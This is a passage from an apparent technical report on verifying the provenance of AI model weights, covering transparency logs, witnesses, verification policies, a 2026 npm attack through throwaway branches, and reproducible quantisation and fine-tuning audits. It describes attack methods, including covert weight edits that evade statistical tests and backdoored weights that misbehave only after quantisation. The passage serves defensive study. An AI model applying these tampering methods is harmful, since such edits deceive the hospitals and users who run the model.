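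The consumer's software has to confirm that the log entry belongs to the artifact it is verifying. *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) reports that Cosign failed to do this before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. A thief with Lab A's signing key could have signed a doctored model, attached the log entry of an unrelated file and passed the check. Lab A could not have discovered this by monitoring the log, because the doctored model would have had no entry there.

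### Witnesses against a dishonest log

An operator can also equivocate. It might show Hospital D a tree with a doctored entry and everyone else a tree without it. Each tree has valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so D cannot detect the deception on its own.

A *witness* is an outside party that co-signs the log's checkpoints. It remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. This takes so little storage and computing that volunteers can do it for free. D accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Anyone who looks for suspicious entries should require the same signatures and check the times on them. Otherwise, the operator could hide new entries by presenting an old checkpoint.

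Valsorda considers ten witnesses and a client that requires signatures from any three. The log's monitors then need signatures from at least eight. Because three plus eight is more than ten, at least one witness must have signed both the client's checkpoint and the monitors' checkpoint, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories. If the monitors accepted seven, the operator could show D a tree signed by three witnesses and show the monitors a different tree signed by the other seven.

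Witnesses don't read a log's entries, so a witness for a log of firmware, the software built into devices, could not tell whether the firmware was genuine, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. The article counts 15 small dedicated devices that custodians around the world run as witnesses, but acknowledges that one Google team is behind all of them, so they are less independent than 15 unrelated witnesses would be. That team's list at Transparency.dev includes witnesses for development and staging, while the production witness is still in preparation.

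Sigstore's position on witnesses is unsettled. Its threat model assumes that several monitors compare checkpoints with one another, but its *Frequently asked questions* mentions a protocol for this only as a plan. The same page names Purdue University as an outside party that checks whether the log remains append-only. Version 2 of Rekor gained support for witnesses in November 2025, according to Sigstore's release notes. This support helps Hospital D only if the public log collects witnesses' signatures and D's software requires them.

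### False entries and unwatched ones

A transparency log issues a receipt for an invented benchmark score just as it does for a true one. According to Birkholz and colleagues, registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. The log still makes Lab A slightly more accountable, because a tester who reruns the benchmark and gets 58% instead of the claimed 71% can point to a signed statement that Lab A cannot quietly withdraw. Lab A could claim that somebody stole its key, but then it would have to admit to a break-in.

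A producer can also mislead by leaving things out. D can refuse statements without a receipt, but it cannot find out about results that Lab A never registered. An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest on its subject. A statement keeps its valid receipt after Lab A has corrected it, so D has to look for withdrawal notices separately. The log doesn't show which hub delivered the file either. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that an artifact uploaded to two registries has the same Sigstore signature in both.

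If a thief signs a doctored model through Lab A's release workflow, the log still issues a valid receipt. If Lab A monitors the log, it can find the entry and cut the attack short, but D may already have loaded the model by then.

Monitoring the log is getting easier. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a free program that anyone with a GitHub project can run to get alerts about unexpected uses of their identity. A website in development would spare producers from running it themselves. But *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, found very little mention of monitors or witnesses, although eight participants used Rekor. This is weak evidence about their habits, since people may not mention everything they do in an interview, but it is still a reason for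 D not to assume that Volunteer C is monitoring the log. D cannot easily do it for C, because only C knows which signatures C meant to make.

### Keeping releases confidential

A public log can reveal plans. Attackers have used the logs of web certificates to find and target new websites, according to *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026). If Lab A signs test versions of an unannounced model through an automated workflow, the certificates in the log may name the project and the branch, and a competitor can search the public dataset for Lab A's name. Lab A cannot delete the entries later. This permanence can also help investigators, as when the log preserved a revealing branch name after an incident at Red Hat.

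The simplest remedy is to log only a digest of each statement. Sigsum (2022) describes a log that records less than Rekor does, with little more than a checksum and signature data and no certificate that names the signer. A digest hides the contents only if nobody can guess them. Suppose a testing company logs the digest of a statement that gives a confidential score for Lab A's published model. An outsider who knows the standard wording could hash the statement with each whole-number score from 0% to 100% and see which of the 101 digests matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the statement before hashing it, and giving that number only to people who may read the score.

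Storing only digests makes the log less useful to outsiders. A journalist checking the two contradictory statements about patient records would see that Lab A had signed two things, but could not tell without the originals that they contradicted each other or even concerned the same model. Valsorda's own log stores digests, so its operator has to keep every original and supply it to monitors on request. If the operator loses an original, nobody can tell whether the loss was an accident or a cover-up.

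Lab A could also keep the log in a private Sigstore instance. This hides the names and dates as well, and Lab A can still give D a receipt. But outsiders can no longer search for misuse of Lab A's name, and D has to install the log's key separately. Each receipt also still reveals the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only breach notices, where any receipt shows how many breaches came before. If Lab A logged only model releases, D could compare its receipts from January and June to work out how many releases Lab A had registered in between.

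| Method | What outsiders can still check | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of full statements | Contents, signer, time and history | Nothing |
| Public log of digests | That a statement they hold is in the log, and that its history is intact | The ability to read or compare statements they do not hold |
| Private log | Receipts that Lab A gives them, if they trust the log's key | All searching and auditing, unless Lab A lets them in |
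| Private log with outside witnesses | The same, and that nobody has rewritten the log | The ability to search or read entries |

The last arrangement is possible because witnesses need only checkpoints and consistency proofs, not the entries. Lab A could keep its test versions in a witnessed private log and register the final model publicly on the day of release. If Lab A later gave an auditor access to the private log, the auditor could confirm that Lab A had not changed or deleted earlier entries.

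## Checking a model on arrival

Hospital D now has to use these signatures, receipts and attestations to decide whether to load a model or refuse it. D plans to run Volunteer C's small version, but first downloads Lab A's original to compare how well the two summarise letters. The original is also simpler to check, because Lab A signed exactly the files that D receives.

### The procedure

1. **Select the trust root.** D's verification policy names the root that may vouch for this model's signer. For Lab A it is Sigstore's public root. D's software never takes a root from the download itself.
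2. **Check the certificate and signature.** The certificate has to lead back to that root, and its key has to match the signature.
3. **Check the receipt.** It has to cover this signature, and the recorded time has to fall within the certificate's ten minutes.
4. **Match the signer to the policy.** The software compares the name and identity provider in the certificate with those D expects for this model. It also compares the model's name and version.
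5. **Recompute the digests.** The software hashes every file, compares the results with the manifest, and looks for missing or extra files.
6. **Check the provenance.** The provenance attestation needs a valid signature of its own and has to describe the same digest. The software then compares its fields with the values D expects.
7. **Load or refuse.** D loads the model only if every step succeeded.

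The first four steps need only the signature file, which is tiny, so D can download it first and reject a wrong signer before spending an hour fetching the weights.

In step 4, D checks the model's name and version. Without this check, anything the accepted signer ever signed would pass, including an outdated version or a different model from the same lab (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*).

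For step 6, SLSA recommends comparing at least the builder, the source repository (the project that holds the code), the build type and the external parameters. Checking the repository excludes models trained from an unofficial copy of Lab A's code, and checking the builder excludes models trained with the official code on the wrong platform.

### Who may sign for a model name?

Software can do most of this automatically, but step 4 requires knowing which signer is entitled to release a model under Lab A's name, and cryptography cannot establish that. Anybody can open an account called "lab-a-official" and get a valid certificate for it. D can find the right name in several ways.

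With *first-use pinning*, D records the signer of the first version it accepts and demands the same signer from then on. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, treats the keys of unfamiliar machines the same way. If D's first copy comes from an impostor, D pins the impostor and will later refuse the real Lab A. Pinning also causes problems when Lab A moves its code to another platform, because its signing name changes and D can't tell from the new signature whether Lab A or a thief made the move.

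An earlier draft of SLSA's guidance therefore requires the producer to authorise any change to what consumers expect. It suggests having two people at the producer approve each change, having consumers approve it, or having the registry forbid changes. If the hospital has to approve the change, its administrator faces the original question again. Pinning is still the best method for Volunteer C, who has no website and is on nobody's list. D can at least make sure C's next file comes from the same person as the file D tested.

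Lab A could publish its signing name on its own web page, which D can reach without going through Hub H. This is safer than printing the name next to the download, because an intruder would have to break into both the website and the hub to deceive D. The check still fails if an intruder edits the page, if D lands on a lookalike site, or if Lab A forgets to update the page after changing its workflow.

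Hub H could check that an account belongs to Lab A and mark it as verified. The mark requires nothing from consumers and can cover thousands of producers, but it shows only who owns the account. An attacker who takes over the account also gets its mark, and one who breaks into the hub can mark other accounts as verified.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* proposes a sturdier scheme for software packages, in which the publisher signs a package and the registry adds a second signature when it accepts the upload. The registry publishes its public key at a fixed web address, along with the *namespaces* (groups of names, such as everything beginning with "lab-a/") it claims authority over. Consumers pin a fingerprint of that key and record which registry they accept for each namespace.

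The proposal addresses *dependency confusion*. A company keeps a private package on its own registry, and an attacker uploads one with the same name and a higher version number to the public registry. The company's software picks the package with the higher number. With pinned registries, the software would refuse the attacker's package because the wrong registry signed it. None of the eight package systems the paper compares requires both signatures and has consumers enforce them.

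The hub's signature would travel with the files, unlike a verified mark. But a registry declares its own namespaces, so two hubs could both claim "lab-a/", and D would have to decide between them. The proposal also assumes that nobody has broken into the company's private registry or stolen a signing key.

The last option is a curated list, such as one a hospital association compiles by phoning each producer. If Lab A changes its signing name before the association updates the list, every member refuses a genuine release, which is annoying but harmless. It's more dangerous if the list still names a project Lab A has abandoned and somebody else has taken over. The list also needs a signature, and D has to know who may sign it.

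These methods fail for different reasons, so D should confirm a name with two of them and then pin it. For Lab A, D could use the lab's website and the association's list.

### A rule that one side writes

D writes down what it will accept in a verification policy, which Lab A need not agree to or even know about. McCann, who also wrote the registry proposal, gives a precise version of such a rule in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026). The paper deals with *executors*, small programs that each plan one step of an AI workflow. A certifier signs a certificate that an executor can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can act on the outside world. The environment that runs the executor then signs a record of the run.

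An organisation accepts another's record only if four conditions all hold. They have rough equivalents for models:

| McCann's condition | Equivalent in Hospital D's policy |
|---|---|
| The consumer accepts the list of approved functions | D accepts the build type, which defines what the provenance fields mean |
| The consumer trusts the software that ran the executor | D trusts the builder |
| The consumer trusts the certifier | D trusts the certificate authority and the signer it names |
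| The list is at least as new as the consumer's minimum version | The model is at least as new as D's minimum version |

McCann calls the condition "unilateral", in contrast to a bilateral agreement, and the consumer can set and change all four entries alone. But a record from an unknown certifier fails the third condition, and the consumer's trust store must contain the environment's public key before software evaluates any of the four. Somebody must have obtained that key securely and decided to rely on it. If each of 20 organisations used its own certifier, the group would again face 380 decisions.

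The rule therefore works between organisations that have no contract with each other, but only if both already rely on the same third party, such as Sigstore.

McCann goes too far in writing that the arrangement "relies only on mathematics", because whoever runs the environment could sign a record of a run that never took place, and the signature would be valid. McCann also leaves open whether two organisations' separate guarantees add up to a guarantee for their combined workflow.

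### A short policy and five deliveries

D's entry for Lab A's model could look like this, in plain words and with invented names:

```
model:               lab-a/base, version 3 or later
trust root:          Sigstore public instance
identity provider:   GitHub
signer:              organisation "lab-a", project "models",
                     workflow "release.yml", branch "main"
receipt:             required
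files:               folder and manifest must match exactly
provenance:          signer and builder: Lab A training cluster
                     source: Lab A's official training code
                     build type: Lab A training job, version 2
                     code branch "main", settings "release"
failure or error:    refuse
```

Five deliveries would fare as follows:

| Delivery | What is different | Deciding step | Result |
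|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Nothing | All steps pass | Load |
| Changed file | One character of the chat template | Step 5: the digest is 03bc… instead of 5d46… | Refuse |
| Wrong signer | "lab-a-official" signed the files | Step 4: wrong organisation | Refuse |
| Right repository, wrong branch | Lab A's workflow ran from the branch "quick-test" | Step 4: wrong branch | Refuse |
| Unsigned extra file | The folder holds a script that the manifest does not list | Step 5: the folder does not match | Refuse |

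The files from the wrong signer may be genuine, since anyone can sign a copy of a public model. D still refuses them because it has no reason to trust that signer.

Small changes to the policy would let some bad deliveries through. If D accepted any signer from the project "models", the test branch would pass. If D used the option to ignore unsigned files, the extra script would pass too.

Petrov's published policy for an internal network accepts any signer whose name begins with the address of the company's own code server. That may be reasonable if only staff have accounts on that server. The same pattern with GitHub's address would accept any GitHub user who can run a workflow.

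### Valid provenance from a throwaway branch

On 1 June 2026 an attacker exploited this kind of gap to publish malicious packages in Red Hat's name on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 packages and more than 90 malicious versions, all with authentic provenance signatures. According to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026), the affected packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week.

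Red Hat's projects used *trusted publishing*, in which an automated workflow publishes a package without a stored password. The project's owners tell npm which workflow may publish by entering the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename in a form. The form also has an optional field for an *environment*, a GitHub setting that can restrict publishing to certain branches, but no field for the branch itself.

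The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker gained control of a Red Hat employee's GitHub account.
2. At 10:53 UTC the account began pushing a counterfeit release workflow to new branches in three repositories. The branches had names such as "oidc-4d5900f3".
3. The workflow ran as soon as it arrived. It asked GitHub for an identity token and used the token to publish infected packages.
4. npm compared the token with the registered details. The organisation and repository were genuine, and the attacker had given the workflow file the expected name, so npm accepted the packages.
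5. The branches disappeared again. The nine that BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

The attacker never got past the review required for changes to Red Hat's main branch, but didn't need to, because npm would accept a release from any branch.

During installation, the packages ran malware that collected passwords and access keys and tried to infect other packages the victim could publish. The attacker also planted files on working branches to infect the computers of developers who opened the project in certain editors, a route that package signatures do not cover.

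The provenance gave an accurate account of where each package came from. The CyberSec Guru's *Supply Chain Crisis* compares two consecutive versions of one package, patch-client:

| Provenance field | Clean version 4.0.3 | Malicious version 4.0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | RedHatInsights/javascript-clients | The same |
| Workflow file | ci.yml | The same |
| Branch | main | oidc-4d5900f3 |

The branch is one of the external parameters, which SLSA advises consumers to compare with expected values. A policy that required "main" would have rejected version 4.0.4. First-use pinning would also have rejected it if the consumer had pinned the branch of an earlier version along with the repository.

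The usual checks did not include the branch. GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* lists tests that npm runs before accepting a package, such as whether the build ran on a cloud machine and whether the repository is public. The counterfeit workflow passed both. npm also offers consumers a command that reports missing or invalid signatures and attestations, but in this case they were present and valid. BoostSecurity argues that even a careful consumer would typically check only whether the provenance came from the expected repository.

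The early reports mixed observation with inference. BoostSecurity could see the branches and the log entries but not Red Hat's settings at npm. Publishing from arbitrary branches had succeeded, so it inferred that Red Hat had not required an environment. It also suspected that the attacker had stolen the employee's credentials from a developer's computer, but labelled this unconfirmed.

The final version of Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), dated 2 July, attributes the takeover of the account to a malicious extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. It dates the account's misuse to 29 May, three days before the first pushes that outsiders recorded. The security company Tenable instead attributes the takeover to a credential that had been in criminals' collections of stolen data for seven weeks. Red Hat's explanation deserves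 more weight because its own staff carried out the forensic work. Red Hat found no product that contained the infected packages.

Nobody has established who was behind the attack. It resembles earlier ones by a group called TeamPCP, but the group had released its tools publicly, so Wiz does not rule out an imitator.

Checking the branch would not stop every attack of this kind. In the TanStack incident three weeks earlier, the malicious packages came from the genuine release workflow on the main branch, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team.

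Some of npm's defences have since improved. Under *staged publishing*, available since May 2026, a new version isn't published until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the attack, but maintainers have to switch it on. GitHub, which runs npm, also announced that version 12 of the npm program would disable installation scripts by default.

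npm's criteria still don't include the branch. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that a package can have several trusted publishers, each with its own repository, workflow and environment. A release needs to match only one of them, so a project that adds a strict entry but leaves an old, lax one in place is no safer. In late August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

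These were JavaScript packages, but Lab A could sign its models through the same kind of GitHub workflow. The name in its certificate would include the branch, so D can avoid Red Hat's problem without an extra tool if its policy compares the whole name.

### Where to enforce the policy

A policy is useful only if D's servers cannot start a model without applying it. Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across a group of servers. Kubernetes can call an *admission controller*, such as Kyverno, before it starts anything. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes, and asked which component can check the bytes that actually arrive.

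Whether an admission controller can check a model's contents depends on how the model reaches the server. If the producer packs the model into a container image and refers to it by digest, the controller can approve that digest, and Kubernetes delivers exactly those bytes. More commonly, KServe downloads loose files from a hub or cloud storage after the controller has given its approval. In that case the controller can check only the address, and the files there may change after approval.

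| How the model reaches the server | Who fetches it | Does the server keep a copy? | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image running beside the model server | Container software | Yes | Before start |
| Container image attached as a read-only disk | Kubernetes | Yes | Before start |
| Container image unpacked by KServe's downloader | KServe | No | During download |
| Loose files from a hub or cloud storage | KServe | No | During download |

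Kliukovkin wrote the second and third methods. KServe has adopted the second, while the third was still under review at the time of the study. Even where a check can run before startup, today's admission tools need special configuration to find the digest of an attached image.

For loose files, Kliukovkin proposes that KServe's downloader verify each model before handing it over. The administrator could give an expected digest, a required signer, or both. KServe's developers have not yet adopted this design. It has two modes:

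- *Enforce* mode refuses to start the model after any failure, including a missing signature, an unreachable trust root or a crash in the checking program. It has to be this strict because an attacker who controls the storage can simply delete the signature.
- *Warn* mode starts the model anyway and reports the problem. It helps an organisation find its unsigned models before switching to enforcement, but it gives no protection.

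Enforce mode lets the same attacker stop a model from starting, a risk Kliukovkin accepts. A hospital that depends on the summaries could limit the damage by keeping a local copy of the last version it accepted.

The study also measured how long the checks would take, using one server and models of up to 140 gigabytes:

| | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
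| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, since the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger model afterwards added nearly 20 minutes, or 53%. That second pass ran at about 118 megabytes per second, close to the limit of the test server's disk, so a faster disk would shorten it considerably. These figures exclude the signature check.

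Packing the model into an image affects starting times more. With an attached 140-gigabyte image, the first start took 76 minutes, about twice as long as with loose files. Later starts on the same server took 11.7 seconds because the server still had a copy of the image. With loose files, KServe had to download the model again, which took about 41 minutes. For a hospital that restarts its server now and then, the image saves time and is easier to check.

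After any startup check has passed, another program that shares the model's disk space could still alter the files. If only the model server restarts, KServe does not run the downloader again, so nothing repeats the check. D should keep other programs away from that disk space. It should also record its acceptance under the model's digest, never its address, because the files at an address can change.

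D can check signatures without waiting for KServe by using Sigstore's model-validation-operator, which Red Hat also ships. The operator can add a signature check to the programs an administrator selects. It checks files that are already on the disk and has no information about where they came from.

D could also run all seven steps when a new version arrives and record its root digest. At each later start, the server would only have to confirm that the model has that digest. An attacker then could not substitute an older signed version, because it has a different digest.

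### How many consumers check?

There seems to be no public count of how many organisations verify the models they download. Kliukovkin observes that producers such as NVIDIA now sign their models, but that checking them at the point of use is still manual.

More is known about checking software packages, though little of it is measured. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, users verify downloaded packages by running a separate command. If they run it after installing a package like Red Hat's, the malware has already run. pnpm, an alternative installer, can block a package before installation, according to documentation from the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger. One of pnpm's settings rejects a new version if it has weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. That setting would probably have let the infected patch-client through, because both the clean and malicious versions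 had provenance.

Even a diligent consumer often finds no provenance attestation to check. npm's *Generating provenance statements* gives the example of a project with 1,267 packages. The registry had signed all of them, but only 74, or about 6%, had a provenance attestation, so a consumer who required one would have had to reject the other 94%. This is one project from the feature's early days, and the share may be higher now.

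D can be stricter because it uses two or three models rather than a thousand packages. It can require a signature from every producer and still make a written exception for Volunteer C's missing provenance.

### Offline networks and mixed roots

Kliukovkin's design uses ordinary keys or certificates for isolated networks, on the grounds that keyless verification needs a connection to the public services. D does not need this restriction, because it can check a Sigstore bundle offline if a technician also brings in a recent copy of the trust root.

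An offline server receives no updates between the technician's visits, and in that time Sigstore may withdraw a key or Lab A may withdraw a model. D should therefore set a maximum age for its copy of the root, say 30 days, and have someone check for withdrawal notices on each visit.

D could instead check models on a connected machine at the edge of its network. That machine would run all seven steps and sign a verification summary with the hospital's own key. The machines inside would need only the hospital's root and a single rule to accept whatever the checking machine has signed. An intruder on the checking machine could approve anything, so D should store the original signatures with the model, where an auditor can check them again.

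D may have three roots: Sigstore's public root for Lab A, a private root for Company B if D signs a contract with it, and the hospital's own. As with SPIFFE bundles, D must not pool them, or Company B's certificate authority could issue a certificate in Lab A's name and D would accept a model signed with it. Trying the public root first and then the private ones has the same flaw. Each model's entry in the policy should name one root and its log keys.

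The checking software also has to keep the roots apart. The Kyverno code that Petrov reproduces locks its shared trust data while it loads a root, so that another check can't replace the data halfway through. D can test its installation by signing a dummy model in Lab A's name with a certificate from a private test authority. If the software accepts the dummy as Lab A's, it is not keeping the roots apart.

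## Keeping the chain intact through fine-tuning, conversion and quantisation

Hospital D's policy works for Lab A's original model, but D wants to run a *derived model*, meaning one made from another by fine-tuning, merging, format conversion or quantisation. All of these change the bytes, so Lab A's signature no longer matches.

CoSAI therefore wants a new signature for every derived model. If Volunteer C signs the quantised file, D can verify that it came from C. But the signature would be just as valid if C had added a backdoor or started from a different model. It does not prove that C's file was derived from Company B's, whatever C writes on the model's page.

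The original producer can avoid the problem by doing the conversion itself. IBM's public code project *gguf* contains automated workflows that convert and quantise IBM's Granite models, test them and publish them under IBM's account. IBM does this only for some of its own models. Lab A is unlikely to quantise Company B's medical version, and B has left the job to volunteers.

### What quantisation does to the weights

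A trained model usually stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation replaces that number with a shorter code, often four bits long, which allows only 16 values. The quantisation software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a *scale*, so that a weight is roughly its code times the scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes code 7, which decodes to 0.14. A model with seven billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to less than five.

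Volunteers mostly quantise models with llama.cpp, whose file format, GGUF, packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file. For each block of weights, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can also use a *calibration file*, which records how much each weight mattered when the model processed a sample of text, to reduce the error in the most important weights.

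### A survey of 198 popular models

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular quantised models an outsider could rebuild byte for byte. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two held no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers picked one file from each, read its header and checked whether the publisher had disclosed four things:

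- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantising program
- the calibration file, if there was one
- the *build environment*, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the program

None of the 198 included enough information to pass. All lacked a record of the build environment, for which GGUF has no field. Nineteen of the model cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter.

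The sources were easier to find. For 148 repositories, or 75%, an outsider could get full-precision weights and any calibration file. This count is generous because it includes repositories where the full-precision weights are the public weights of whatever base model the publisher names. For a fine-tuned model, those may be the parent's weights, which aren't enough to rebuild the published file, just as nobody could rebuild C's file from Lab A's original. If the repository itself has to contain a full-precision GGUF version, the number falls to 111.

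The result of zero describes what publishers disclose, not whether the files can be reproduced. An outsider can guess the build environment, rebuild the file and compare the bytes. If they match, no record is needed. Liu and Tsai managed this for three of the 198 files and did not try most of the others. They had also not shown that the build environment makes a difference for 44 files, mainly because these use simpler formats that don't involve a search for the best scale.

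### Rebuilding eight files

For a closer test, Liu and Tsai chose four of the repositories, all from a publisher called bartowski who discloses more than most. Each offered a four-bit and an eight-bit version of a Qwen model. The researchers first used only what the model card gave them, which was the llama.cpp release, the calibration file and the name of the quantisation type. They then added the facts that the card left out. On an x86 processor, the kind that Intel and AMD make, they counted these matching tensors:

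| Model | Version | Card alone | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8-bit | All 339 | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4-bit | 170 of 339 | No full match |

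The cards alone therefore reproduced one file of the eight, and the missing facts brought the total to seven.

One of those facts was the *per-tensor recipe*. In the file labelled "Q4_K_M", a name that suggests four bits throughout, the publisher had left some tensors at 32 bits and given others five, six or eight. The file's header lists these choices, so a rebuilder can copy them, but the program's standard Q4_K_M setting does not produce them. The researchers could not rebuild any of the publisher's 23 quantised versions of the smallest model from the type name alone, but could rebuild all of them once they had the recipe.

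The other was a compiler setting called *floating-point contraction*. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round once at the end, or it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results sometimes differ in the last digit, which is usually harmless. But when two scales are almost equally good, that digit determines which one the program picks, and a different scale leads to different codes throughout the block. In the release used for the Qwen3.5 files, the program rounds twice by default on x86, so the recipe was enough there. On Arm processors, which Apple and many phone makers use, it rounds once by default, and the four-bit files matched only after the researchers switched contraction off.

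On Arm, still only five out of eight matched. Two of the eight-bit files failed there because of a single tensor, in which blocks of zeros had different codes for the same value.

The four-bit 7B file did not match on either kind of processor. It came from an older release, which tailors the quantising program to the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting but did not find the one the publisher had used.

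They could not recreate the calibration file either. They ran the 0.8B model on the text that its card links to and got a file with the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values was identical to the published one. The values typically differed by about one part in 18,000, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors when they quantised the model again. Anyone who wants others to check a quantised model must therefore publish the calibration file itself, not just a link to the text.

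This was a small trial, and a publisher who discloses less would have been harder to check. But it shows that a few easily recorded facts can determine whether a check is possible. Switching contraction off also doesn't seem to reduce quality. On one model, it changed *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. A proposal to switch it off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

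### The manifest that Volunteer C should sign

Liu and Tsai want whoever quantises a model to sign a list of everything that went into the job. For Volunteer C, it could look like this, with invented digests:

```
file:               C's 4-bit model              digest c702…
source:             Company B's medical model    root digest 4b6e…
converted source:   full-precision GGUF file     digest 88d1…
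program:            llama.cpp, release b9222
build:              gcc on x86, contraction off
recipe:             Q4_K_M, with the format of every tensor
calibration file:   published with the model     digest a94c…
other parts:        tokenizer, chat template     digest 3fe8…
```

C can put all of this into an ordinary SLSA provenance statement. SLSA doesn't require these particular entries, so D's policy has to.

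D then checks the file as follows:

1. It verifies C's signature on the manifest and compares the digest of the file it received.
2. It verifies Company B's signature on the medical model and checks that the root digest is 4b6e….
3. It converts B's model to a full-precision GGUF file and compares the result with 88d1…. Liu and Tsai tried this step on one repository and got an exact match.
4. It compiles the named release with the stated settings, checks the calibration file's digest and quantises the model according to the recipe.
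5. It compares every tensor with C's file, then the tokenizer, the chat template and the remaining metadata.

In step 5, D has to compare the tensors and the metadata separately because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's local path into the finished model, so two untampered copies can differ as whole files. D has to check the metadata as well as the tensors because that is where an altered chat template would be.

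If C had changed a single code, one tensor would differ and D would refuse the file. If everything matches, D no longer has to trust C's claim about the quantisation. But D has then made its own copy of the model and hardly needs C's, so rebuilding makes most sense when one organisation does it for many others. For example, a hospital association could rebuild C's file once and publish the signed result in a transparency log.

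D should not accept a near match, because when the build environment is unknown, honest copies differ slightly and an attacker can hide changes among those differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random changes could go unnoticed. A few well-chosen changes can do more. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edit. The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. Such an edit can also evade the kind of check that Sharif's proposed quantisation record relies on.

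Checking a random sample of blocks does not help much either. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 were altered, D would have to check roughly 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and it would still need to download the 14-gigabyte source.

### What an exact match cannot catch

Rebuilding shows that Volunteer C quantised Company B's model faithfully, but if that model has a backdoor, a faithful copy has it too. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantised to GGUF. In that case C would be honest, every digest would match, and any tests B ran on its own version would have missed the problem. Hospital D therefore has to test the quantised file.

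C also chooses the calibration file. The manifest records which file C used, but anyone who rebuilds the model with that file will reproduce its effects. The chat template is easier to check, because D can compare it with the one B signed.

### Auditing a fine-tuning job

Company B's own step is harder to check, because repeating it takes graphics processors, the medical texts and arithmetic that gives the same result every time. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn describe training a model with 1.6 billion weights so that each training step gives identical bits on several kinds of processor. They fixed the order of every sum and the way every machine draws random numbers. Training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software, but anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer, and many volunteers together could repeat the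 whole run. Gensyn also published all its training data, which Company B may not be able to do with the medical texts.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, aim for something cheaper, an audit of a fine-tuning job by one party with access to the data. If the hospital association audited Company B in this way, the job would go roughly like this:

1. B and the association agree on the settings, the texts and the digest of Lab A's model.
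2. B trains and records a digest for every step. Every few steps it also saves a checkpoint, with everything it needs to resume from there.
3. B seals the records, so that it can't change them later.
4. Only then does the association draw random steps to check.
5. For each one it loads the last checkpoint before that step, repeats the training from there and compares the results bit by bit.

The agreed digest prevents B from secretly starting with a cheaper model. In a test version that omitted the record of the agreed base model and settings, the checker no longer detected such a swap.

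Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every one, though only on the same type of processor with the same software. The settings that made this possible slowed the training of a 7B model by 13% to 50%. In a trial with 100 steps, they planted three false records and drew ten steps at random to audit. The audit stopped at the eighth, which was recorded as leaving the weights unchanged, although the recalculation showed that they had changed. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

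A small sample can easily miss a small fraud. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With 200 steps and ten checks, that is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. The real chance is somewhat higher, because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen one. Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds by checking steps with unusual records more often. This worked well when the trainer had changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) but poorly when it had skipped updates, and in one comparison it made the audit 38% slower than plain random sampling.

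A poisoned text would pass the audit if it was part of the agreed collection. The audit is still useful against a company that cuts corners, since skipping work saves money only if the company does it in many steps.

### Signing an adapter separately

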